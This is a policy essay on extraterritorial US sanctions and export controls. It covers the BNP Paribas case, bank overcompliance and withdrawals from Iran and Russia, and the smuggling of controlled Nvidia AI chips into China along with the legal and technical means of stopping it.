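Most of the money was Sudanese. In 1997, soon after the United States imposed its embargo on Sudan, the bank's Geneva subsidiary became the only European correspondent of a bank owned by the Sudanese government. By 2006 the subsidiary's letters of credit, which are bank guarantees of payment used in trade, financed about a quarter of Sudan's exports and a fifth of its imports. More than 90 per cent of these letters were in dollars.

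Employees left out the clients' names to get the payments past the filters in New York. Until 2004 the bank's written policy was never to mention Sudanese clients in messages to American banks. Employees also used what they called "satellite banks", small institutions outside Sudan with accounts in Geneva. A Sudanese bank moved money to a satellite bank's account inside BNP Paribas, where no American could see the transfer. A day or two later the satellite bank sent the same sum through New York in its own name, and the delay made the two transfers harder to connect.

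Several employees said they had not believed that US sanctions applied to foreign banks. An American law firm had partly encouraged this belief in 2004 by advising that BNP Paribas itself might escape penalties if a US bank outside the group cleared the payments. By July 2006 further legal advice had made that belief indefensible, and the bank acknowledged in its own policy that foreign banks had to take US sanctions into account for dollar payments. It still processed another $6.4 billion for Sudanese clients over the next year. Compliance officers objected several times, and one senior executive dismissed their concerns at a meeting and asked that nobody take minutes. The bank decided to stop its Sudanese dollar business only in June 2007, the month after OFAC officials raised it with executives in New York.

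Under its plea agreement with the Department of Justice, BNP Paribas forfeited $8.83 billion and paid a $140 million fine. The agreement set the fine at twice the bank's gain from the offence, which implies a gain of $70 million and a total penalty about 128 times as large. A bank that expects a penalty on this scale has reason to obey even if its chance of having to pay is below one per cent. The gain figure was negotiated for the plea and may leave out some of the value of keeping the clients, but the ratio would stay very large under any plausible correction.

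The authorities also restricted the bank's use of dollars. They suspended dollar clearing for one year, but only for selected business lines and offices, and banned the bank for two years from clearing dollars for outside banks in New York and London, according to the Money Laundering Bulletin's *BNP Paribas pays $8.9bn*. As part of the settlement, the Federal Reserve (2014) also ordered a programme to ensure that the bank complied with US sanctions law worldwide.

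### What French law allowed

Christian Noyer, the governor of the Bank of France, said French regulators had found no breach of French or United Nations rules by BNP Paribas (Thomas, *French central bank says closely watching BNP's U.S. case*). According to the bank's *Sudan Litigation* (2025), Swiss and European sanctions at the time barred financing for weapons and military equipment but did not restrict ordinary trade in goods such as oil, cotton and grain. Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, accepted that an offence deserved punishment but called the size of the reported penalty unreasonable (Fortune, 2014). The French banking supervisor, the ACPR (2014), let the bank keep all its licences.

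In 2026 French politicians were still citing the BNP Paribas case as an example of American overreach. The American argument was stronger than a committee record from the Assemblée nationale suggests. The record describes the use of the dollar as the only connection with the United States, but BNP Paribas sent some of the payments through its own New York branch and deceived the American banks that handled others.

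Not everyone in France thought the business acceptable, either. A manager in Geneva called the situation in Darfur a "humanitarian catastrophe" in 2004, and a Paris executive warned in 2007 that nobody would understand why the bank stayed in Sudan. JusticeInfo's *BNP 'knew' it was breaking Sudan sanctions in 2000s* reports that French investigators concluded in 2021 that the bank had kept track of changes in international rules as they happened. They added that only the American case and the risk of severe punishment had ended the transactions. There was some moral unease but very little local pressure, and neither was enough to stop a profitable business.

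The legal status of the conduct is in dispute. According to the law firm Peters & Peters, a New York jury applied Swiss law in October 2025, found the bank liable for harm to three Sudanese refugees, and awarded them $20.75 million. The bank appealed. It says that the Swiss and US governments filed briefs in May 2026 supporting its legal arguments, and that the Swiss government objects to liability under Swiss law for conduct that was legal in Switzerland. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

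BNP Paribas was an extreme case, but there have been others. Taché lists nine French companies that have each paid more than $100 million to the United States since 2010, almost $14 billion in all, for sanctions offences, bribery or financing terrorism. Nearly all such cases end in settlements, so judges rarely decide whether the American authorities had jurisdiction. The doubts Voetelink reports about the dollar link have therefore done little to help companies that might have relied on them.

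### The withdrawal from Iran

Iran is a clearer test of secondary sanctions because European governments openly wanted their companies to stay after the United States restored its sanctions in 2018, and the EU's Blocking Regulation forbade the companies to comply with them. The companies left anyway. According to Taché, the French companies that had returned to Iran after 2015 gradually withdrew, including the oil company Total (now TotalEnergies), which abandoned projects worth several billion dollars.

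Total explained its position in a May 2018 statement, saying that American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing operations, that American investors held more than 30 per cent of its shares, and that it had over $10 billion of capital in the United States. It had spent less than €40 million on its Iranian gas project. The EU could promise legal protection but couldn't replace the banks or the shareholders. Total's Chinese partner, the state-owned China National Petroleum Corporation, took over its share of the project and then pulled out too.

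Taché also mentions Air France, which closed its Tehran route in September 2018, little more than two years after reopening it. The airline blamed weak commercial results. Sanctions probably contributed by driving away business travellers, but a company can leave a sanctioned country because it has lost customers rather than because it fears punishment. Counts of departing firms therefore overstate how many left out of fear.

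### The threat of December 2023

Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates did not join the Western sanctions on Russia after 2022, and their banks could lawfully serve Russian customers. On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed an order that allowed the Treasury to sanction foreign banks for transactions involving Russia's military industry. Debevoise's *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024) explains that the order targets conduct wholly outside the United States and covers indirect help, such as services to a customer who deals with that industry. Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) notes that the Treasury could sanction a bank whether it took part "knowingly or unknowingly".

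Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that anyone supporting the Russian war effort was "at risk of losing access to the US financial system" (quoted in Tandon, 2023, *U.S. Starts Targeting Banks That Help Russian War in Ukraine*).

Banks reacted within weeks. In January 2024 the press reported that Turkish banks had suspended payments and ended relations with nearly all their Russian counterparts. By 1 February they had begun closing Russian companies' accounts, according to The Moscow Times' *Turkish Banks Close Russian Corporate Accounts Over Secondary Sanctions* (2024). In March, Reuters' *China, Türkiye, UAE banking scrutiny hampers Russia's oil payments* (2024) described long delays in payments to Russian oil companies. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb says banks in Central Asia also reportedly delayed or refused Russian business.

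These accounts rely mostly on consultants, business owners and unnamed sources, and they don't show how much trade the banks stopped for good, since delayed payments may still arrive. But the timing fits the order closely, and banks in several countries that disagreed with Washington about Russia acted similarly. The lack of a knowledge requirement helps explain their caution. A bank that can lose its dollar account through an honest mistake has to investigate every doubtful customer or take the cheaper option of turning some away.

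### What German banks did

The best figures on how banks respond to sanctions come from Germany. *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2018) uses confidential reports that German banks must file monthly with the Bundesbank, the country's central bank. The reports cover what the banks own and owe abroad, with foreign branches and subsidiaries listed separately from their parents. The study uses about 2.4 million observations from 2002 to 2015, each recording one bank's position in one country in one month.

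In those years the EU imposed financial sanctions in eleven episodes, some of them to carry out UN decisions. Efing and colleagues compared how a bank's assets in a sanctioned country changed after sanctions began with how they changed in countries not under sanctions.

| Where the bank office was | Change in its assets in a sanctioned country |
|---|---|
| Germany | −38% |
| Abroad, all offices | No significant change |
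| Members of the Financial Action Task Force, including Germany | −27% |
| Outside the Task Force | +66% |

The Financial Action Task Force is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Efing and colleagues used membership in it as a rough sign of how seriously a country polices its banks.

Lending might fall because a country in crisis wants fewer loans. The study therefore also compared offices lending to the same country in the same month. The gap between offices in Germany and offices abroad hardly changed, so it must come mainly from the banks' own decisions. Offices outside the Task Force held only 2.6 per cent of the assets that German banks' foreign offices had in sanctioned countries at the end of 2015, so their 66 per cent increase replaced only a small part of the lost lending. In the version that Efing, Goldbach and colleagues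 (2023) published under the same title, the foreign offices as a whole increased their lending, so the leak looks larger than in the first version.

The extra loans were not necessarily evasion. The data don't identify individual borrowers, so the loans may have gone to customers who were not under sanctions. The 2018 paper suggests that banks moved lawful business to places with lighter paperwork. EU sanctions also don't generally bind a subsidiary incorporated outside the EU, though they bind a European bank's foreign branches.

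Offices outside both the EU and the Task Force lent relatively more after sanctions by the EU alone, but the study found no such shift after UN sanctions, which every country has to enforce.

This evidence does not measure the effect of American secondary sanctions. EU sanctions are domestic law for a bank in Frankfurt, and the study shows that they have less effect as business moves to offices elsewhere. The threat of losing access to dollars should be harder to avoid this way, because it applies to all of a bank's offices. The reactions in Turkey and the withdrawal from Iran make this a reasonable inference, but it still needs to be tested with a comparable study of banks threatened with American sanctions.

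### Overcompliance

Banks refuse some lawful business for fear of breaching a rule, a practice called overcompliance. They do this because checking whether a small customer's deal is permitted may cost more than the customer brings in, and a mistake could cost far more.

The German figures are consistent with this. An asset freeze usually names a limited number of people and companies, yet banks in Germany cut their assets in the sanctioned country as a whole by 38 per cent. Some of that fall will have come from lost business with sanctioned parties that were important to the local economy, and the data cannot separate this from cuts in business with parties that were not sanctioned.

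In 2025 the United States sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court, including the French judge Nicolas Guillou. According to Taché, the effects include lost access to Visa and Mastercard payments and the closure of accounts by non-American banks. No European law required a European bank to refuse the judges as customers.

The harm to aid and medicine is worse. US sanctions on Iran exempt most medicines and medical supplies, but an importer still has to find a bank that will handle the payment. Human Rights Watch, in *Maximum Pressure* (2019), documented how banks and companies refused exempt trade, leaving Iranian patients without some specialised treatments, including a Swedish company's dressings for epidermolysis bullosa, a disease that makes the skin blister and tear. Charities have similar trouble. In Eckert, Guinane and Hall's survey of American non-profits working abroad,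 *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017), about two-thirds reported difficulties with banks, most often delayed transfers. Sanctions and rules against terrorist financing both cause many of these problems, and the survey doesn't separate their effects.

Governments have responded with wider exemptions and reassuring letters. These help only a little, because they make aid payments legal but not profitable enough to justify the risk. A clear promise not to penalise banks for honest mistakes in these payments would address that risk, though smugglers would try to exploit it.

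An enforcing state may privately welcome overcompliance, since foreign banks then enforce more than the law requires at their own expense. But overcompliance also weakens traders' incentive to obey. If a bank refuses all Iranian or Russian business, a trader who keeps to permitted goods is no better off than one who doesn't.

### Firms with little to lose

The threat of exclusion has little force against a bank that does no business in dollars. In 2012 the US Treasury cut off the Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank that belonged to China National Petroleum Corporation, for dealing with Iranian banks. Kunlun remained the main channel for payments between China and Iran, so larger Chinese banks could leave this trade to it and protect their dollar accounts. But Kunlun's parent company still had access to the United States, and Kunlun narrowed its Iranian business when the American sanctions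 returned in 2018.

Some of China's independent refineries are in a similar position. They sell mainly at home, have little need for American finance, and have kept buying discounted Iranian oil. China has since issued an order protecting five refineries from US sanctions. The big Indian refiners that reconsidered their Russian purchases in 2025 had much more business to lose abroad.

Changing currency fully protects a trader from sanctions only if its bank can manage without dollars. During the BNP Paribas affair, Noyer suggested that companies trading between China and Europe should use euros or renminbi, as Private Banker International reported. A payment in renminbi avoids the New York filter and removes the link that primary sanctions depend on, but a bank that still has dollar business to lose remains exposed to secondary sanctions. Much of Russia's trade with China was already in renminbi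 and roubles when Chinese banks began delaying payments in 2024.

Payments that move to other systems are also hard to study. *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data* (Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2022) examined individual bank accounts in the euro area's system for large payments, but could not rule out evasion through other systems, such as China's CIPS.

### Building around the dollar

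*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is the best-known account of this kind of power. Global networks tend to run through a few central points, because new users gain most by joining where others already are. A state with legal authority over such a point can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also deny others access, which they call the chokepoint effect. A chokepoint is a service, market or component that firms need and that one state can withhold. Dollar clearing in New York allows both surveillance and denial, since the messages that let a bank block a payment also show who is paying whom.

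Their argument implies that each time a state uses a chokepoint, it reminds others of their dependence and gives them a reason to build an alternative. Jack Lew, then the US Treasury secretary, gave a similar warning in 2016 about the overuse of sanctions. Donald Trump said during his 2024 campaign that he would remove sanctions that threatened the dollar's dominance, according to Institut Montaigne's *US Extraterritoriality* (2024). Daniel McDowell's *Bucking the Buck* (2023) finds that governments facing or fearing US sanctions do try to reduce their use of the dollar, for instance by moving reserves into gold, but with limited success.

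The features that make a payment system a chokepoint also make it hard to replace. A new system is of little use until many others join, and the first to join are often those under sanctions, which makes joining risky for everyone else. Britain, France and Germany faced this problem with INSTEX, a company they set up in 2019 to let European firms trade with Iran without sending money across the border. It completed one transaction, a delivery of medical goods in 2020, and its owners decided to close it in 2023.

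The dollar's overall position has barely changed. In the Bank for International Settlements' latest three-yearly survey, in April 2025, the dollar was on one side of 89 per cent of foreign-exchange trades, slightly more than in 2022. The renminbi's share rose from 7 to 8.5 per cent. In May 2026 Taché still treated Europe's financial dependence as a long-term problem, and reported that many European companies preferred obeying US sanctions to risking their access to the American market.

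These totals can hide a real loss of control, however, because an alternative to the dollar can defeat a particular sanction by handling only the forbidden trade. Iran has needed a handful of refineries and a few banks willing to do without American business, and Russia can attract such firms with a much larger trade.

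## How controlled AI chips reach China

A trader can switch from dollars to renminbi, but a Chinese laboratory that wants the best AI chips must get them, directly or indirectly, from Nvidia or another American designer. Chips therefore give the United States a tighter chokepoint than the dollar does, but one that is harder to enforce, because a bank needs its New York account every day, while a chip costs about as much as a car and keeps working after the sale, whoever has it. Smugglers rely on diversion, which means moving a controlled item from its declared buyer to a forbidden one.

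### What US law controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, can require a licence to export a chip from the United States, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it to a new user or use within one foreign country. If a firm in Kuala Lumpur imports a server from California and sells it to another firm there, which ships it to Shenzhen, the three steps are an export, a transfer and a re-export, and each may need its own licence.

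TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States. The foreign direct product rule still covers them because TSMC uses American tools. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), BIS extended this approach to more of the foreign-made equipment that chip factories use.

The rules also forbid anyone from buying, storing, financing or using a controlled item that they know was exported illegally. A laboratory in Shenzhen can therefore break US law by using such a server, although US officers cannot go there to seize it. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must show that the defendant broke the rules wilfully, and the maximum sentence is 20 years. BIS can impose civil fines without proving intent.

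BIS introduced its broad controls on advanced chips on 7 October 2022 (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023) and tightened them a year later. Since 2025 the US has both loosened and tightened the rules. The Biden administration's last major measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have extended licensing to most of the world, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule and never enforced it. In April 2025 the new administration required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but it relented in July. That autumn BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, then suspended that change until 9 November 2026, with the option of prolonging the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

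In January 2026 BIS relaxed its licensing policy for some stronger chips, including the H200, which is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell processors. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse licences for China with case-by-case review. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register, an exporter may send China at most half as much of a product as it ships to American customers, and the buyer must screen remote users. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s.

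Congress now wants to limit this discretion. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which would ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Faisal adds that the bill would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

Such reversals make the rule harder to defend on moral grounds. A trader can reasonably ask why selling an H200 to China is a crime under one policy and a licensed business under the next. The American answer is that a licence lets the government choose the buyer and the quantity. That is a coherent reason for control, but it gives a foreign distributor little reason to think the chip's arrival in China is wrong in itself.

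### Subsidiaries and rented chips

Chinese companies can also obtain American computing power without smuggling, by buying chips through a subsidiary in another country or renting time on a foreign data centre's chips.

On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible enforcement gap of 18 months in which Chinese firms may have bought Blackwell chips abroad without licences. Trump administration officials disputed that there was a gap. If the requirement had always applied, any such sales were violations that BIS failed to stop, but if it had lapsed, they were lawful.

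Renting was more clearly legal. US controls apply to hardware, and a Chinese company that trains a model on servers in Malaysia imports no hardware. In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI described this arrangement as generally permitted, subject to sanctions lists and limits on certain uses.

BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence for chips going to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Exporters and data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese parent counts as a Chinese customer.

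The licensing threshold for data centres is 12 million points of processing performance, according to Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026), and those already above it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. US export rules usually calculate these points by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit would be roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model.

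The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social networks. Some large Chinese technology companies both run such systems and train advanced models. A data centre operator that relies on the exemption therefore has to know who its customer is and what the customer is computing, and BIS has to trust the operator's account or find a way to check it.

### What Chinese law forbids

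China's own law also applies to these imports. The Customs Law requires importers to declare goods truthfully and pay what they owe, and it treats evading customs supervision as smuggling. Chips and servers generally enter free of ordinary tariffs under a World Trade Organization agreement on information technology, but importers owe 13 per cent value-added tax.

Carrying a suitcase of undeclared chips past customs can be a crime in China too, because Article 153 of the Criminal Law punishes people who evade a substantial amount of tax by smuggling. A 2014 interpretation by China's highest court and prosecution office sets the minimum at 100,000 yuan of evaded tax for individuals and 200,000 for companies. At a tax rate of 13 per cent, an individual reaches the minimum with undeclared goods worth about 770,000 yuan, roughly the price of four H100s.

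However, these provisions make it an offence to deceive customs, not to lack an American licence. An importer who declares the servers correctly and pays the tax complies with them, even if the servers left Malaysia in breach of US law. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) mentions in passing that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. That fits sales of chips already in the country, but an importer who brought them in under false papers can still be liable. The Chinese government has also restricted purchases of some Nvidia chips itself, so it is not simply indifferent to the trade.

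Some public institutions in China leave purchases of restricted chips in official records, which suggests that they do not expect the police to object. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS (2026) reports that the chips were part of larger contracts with companies that lacked the relevant credentials, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry.

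### From the seller to the final user

| Step | Who could notice | Duty to check or report | Whose law the diversion breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer or server maker | Sales, compliance and support staff | Must not sell knowing that a violation will follow; must file export data for goods leaving the US | US law |
| Distributor or third-country buyer | Distributor, data-centre landlord, bank | Must follow US licence terms; US banks must report suspicious payments | US law; local law if the buyer commits fraud |
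| Shipment to China | Freight agents, customs officers on both sides | Must give customs true declarations | US law; local or Chinese customs law if the papers are false |
| Reseller in China | Brokers, customers, journalists | No duty to the US government that anyone can enforce locally | US law, but not ordinarily Chinese law |
| Final user | Staff, technicians, readers of procurement records | The same | US law if the user knows the chips' history, but not ordinarily Chinese law |

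US export rules encourage companies to disclose their own violations but impose no general duty to report someone else's. A distributor who suspects a customer must refuse the sale but usually does not have to report the suspicion. The customer may then find another supplier.

Ignoring such suspicions is lucrative. In one case Epoch AI lists, about 2,000 chips with a manufacturer's price of around $50 million sold in China for $103 million. Some of the difference covers transport, middlemen and risk, but plenty is left to pay anyone whose silence the smugglers need.

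The biggest US prosecution concerns Supermicro, a Californian server maker. Prosecutors accuse people at the company of helping to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips. According to the indictment, the servers went to an intermediary, referred to as Company-1, that had no capacity to store or use so many, and brokers then sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI notes that the original indictment explicitly placed only $510 million worth of servers in China, all shipped in April and May 2025.

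On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department announced a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one. It names two of the original defendants, Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang, and adds Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. ChinaTechNews.com's *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) reports the government's allegation that Shao used his companies to hide orders for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore. Inspectors allegedly saw non-working replicas in place of servers that were already gone. No jury has yet weighed these accusations, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

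Megaspeed had already attracted suspicion because it had bought more processors than were found at its sites. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but they may also have been in transit, in storage or somewhere Nvidia did not look. C4ADS adds that Megaspeed's layers of ownership may lead back to China. That would justify closer checks, but it would not show where the processors went.

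Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, involved a company in Texas, Hao Global. The company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling and illegal exports. Prosecutors said that the company, its owner and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using false descriptions of the goods and their buyers. The authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. On the day of the announcement, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China.

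Both prosecutions depended on people and goods that American authorities could reach. Supermicro's staff in California could see the orders, and the Gatekeeper defendants handled chips in American warehouses. Once a server is in Shenzhen, most of the people who can see it wanted it sent there.

### How many chips

Epoch AI's estimate, the most detailed published, is that chips with the computing capacity of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 3 per cent of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's total.

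The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from chips that left legitimate channels. Epoch AI added up the allegations in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered this total because some allegations are false and some diverted chips never reached China, and raised the result to account for undetected smuggling.

Supermicro accounts for 141,000 of the alleged total, Megaspeed for 111,000 and all other cases for 30,000. If three-quarters of the Supermicro share, half of the Megaspeed share and all of the rest reached China, a simplified estimate is about 191,000. Epoch AI's typical discount of 20 per cent for inaccurate reports reduces this to 153,000.

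| Share of smuggling that investigators detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 10% | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI puts the detection rate between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent. It chose the median partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chips. Its full simulation, which draws thousands of random values for each uncertain quantity, gives a median of 530,000 for this half of the estimate.

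The other calculation starts from the market inside China, where journalists have counted dozens of sellers and described the size of their deals. Epoch AI used these reports to set ranges for the number of sellers and the chips each sells in a year, then multiplied the two. After adding an allowance for buyers who bypass these sellers, it arrived at about 700,000 chips. The upper end is especially uncertain because a few very large sellers could raise the total enormously.

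The two results only partly support each other. They use different evidence, but some cases appear in both, and both depend on a guess about what reporters missed.

Earlier estimates were lower. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk, later projected that figure through 2025. Epoch AI converted the results into common units:

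| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI's total through 2025 is 23 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's in chips and 47 per cent higher in computing capacity. Much of the gap arises because Epoch AI believes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each of which counts as more than two H100s, while ChinaTalk assumed a larger share of older models. The three estimates are also less independent than they look, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

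The C4ADS figures are far smaller because C4ADS counted only documented cases. Besides the university purchases, it traced 50 shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It included only chips that the records explicitly named, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The findings confirm that the routes exist but are a poor guide to the total volume.

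Even a single prosecution can produce different estimates of the number of chips involved. At $25,000 per chip, the price implied by two other cases on Epoch AI's list, the $160 million in Operation Gatekeeper would buy about 6,400 H100s. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 because the plea deal indicates that this many reached China. The larger figure includes attempted exports, which matter for a prison sentence but don't increase China's computing power.

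### Nvidia's position

Nvidia long said it had found no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. It was the first time he had acknowledged this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

Huang denied that Nvidia had broken the rules. He said it had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them to China or would do so, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspections in which, Huang said, Megaspeed seemed unwilling to show it some of the boxes. But he said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating, according to AP's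 *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The new indictment followed five days later.

Sincere belief is not a complete defence. BIS rules define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. The legal question is therefore what Nvidia's staff saw and when, which the public record does not settle. It counts in Nvidia's favour that it stopped supplying Megaspeed well before the charges. But Megaspeed had bought a great many processors by then, and Nvidia was better placed than any government to compare Megaspeed's purchases with its data centres.

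Nvidia also argues that chips are hard to track through a supply chain of server makers, cloud companies and data centres, but it now does more to track them. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Faisal, citing The Information, says that Nvidia also asks these providers for customer lists before it allocates chips to them. Providers have a strong reason to comply because chips are scarce and a provider that refuses can lose its place in the queue.

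### End-use checks

An end-use check is a visit to see whether a controlled item is where the buyer said it would be. American officers need the host government's permission because they have no enforcement powers abroad. In China they also need the help of the Ministry of Commerce, which arranges and attends the visits under a 2004 understanding.

Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days, it can begin moving the company to the Entity List, its main export blacklist. In December 2022, BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List because China's commerce ministry had allowed the checks. The Chinese government had not accepted that the American controls were right, but its companies needed the goods.

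The remote-access rule applies the same pressure to countries. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and lists import restrictions and tighter chip licensing among the possible consequences. The threat could persuade a state that hopes to host data centres to cooperate. It could also lead a government to do just enough to avoid punishment. The rule leaves BIS to decide what counts as tolerance.

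Inspections can fail even when they are permitted. The alleged replicas in the Supermicro case would have fooled an inspector who only counted boxes, and an operator with advance notice can move real servers into place for the day. BIS is also short of staff. In 2025, CNAS researchers noted that it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. More officers, surprise visits and tests that run workloads on the servers would help, and Washington can at least fix the shortage of officers itself.

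### Rewards for informants

Diversion on this scale needs many people, including sales staff, warehouse workers, freight agents and technicians. Any of them might report it for enough money. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines the government collects. The Business Times does not list it among the three export-control bills in the defence package.

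Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed in 2025 to pay about $140 million over illegal exports to China. An informant entitled to 10 to 30 per cent of a penalty that size would receive $14 million to $42 million, many times what a warehouse manager could expect for keeping quiet. Such a reward also undermines trust within a smuggling ring, since every new member is another potential informant.

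But a share of the fine is worthless if the government cannot collect the fine. An employee who exposes Supermicro or Nvidia can expect the defendant to be solvent and have American assets, but one who exposes a shell company in Hong Kong may get nothing. Payments from a fixed fund, based on the value of the chips, would reach more of the people who see the later stages. Those people also run greater risks, because the United States can protect an informant in California from being fired but can do little for one in Shenzhen.

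### Location verification

If a chip's location could be verified remotely, no inspector would be needed. In the most demanding version of this check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 100·t kilometres away.

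If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a valid reply within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away and can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,500 kilometres to the north-east. A slow network makes a chip look further away than it is, but a chip can look nearer only if someone has stolen its key. The method is therefore better at clearing honest customers than at locating smuggled chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) cites a best accuracy of about 20 miles, which is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to distinguish neighbouring warehouses.

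The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and The Business Times reported on 9 December 2026 that it was in the House's final version of the defence bill and on track to pass within days. Neither chamber had yet voted on that text. Congress has passed the annual defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law.

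The Act's effect will depend heavily on the Commerce Department. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Either signals from the chip or periodic audits at the buyer's site would satisfy this requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic visits give a dishonest operator time to prepare, and that nuclear inspectors rely on surprise for this reason. The objection is sound, and the Supermicro allegations illustrate it. If the department chose audits, the Act would mostly add more inspections of the kind that smugglers have allegedly already cheated.

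The American chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but its decision to impose Fleet Intelligence on customers suggests that at least basic tracking is practical.

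Verification has gaps that better engineering won't close. A chip without an internet connection doesn't reply, and the cause could be theft, a power cut or a secure network. Chips that Nvidia sold before the requirement may never be verified. A chip can also be in its approved location in Malaysia while a prohibited customer uses it remotely from Beijing. Finding a server in Shenzhen does not recover it. In the compliance condition, verification raises d, the chance of detection, but does not change c, the chance of collecting a penalty. It mainly deters buyers who want more chips, because the supplier can refuse their next order.

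### How much depends on local support

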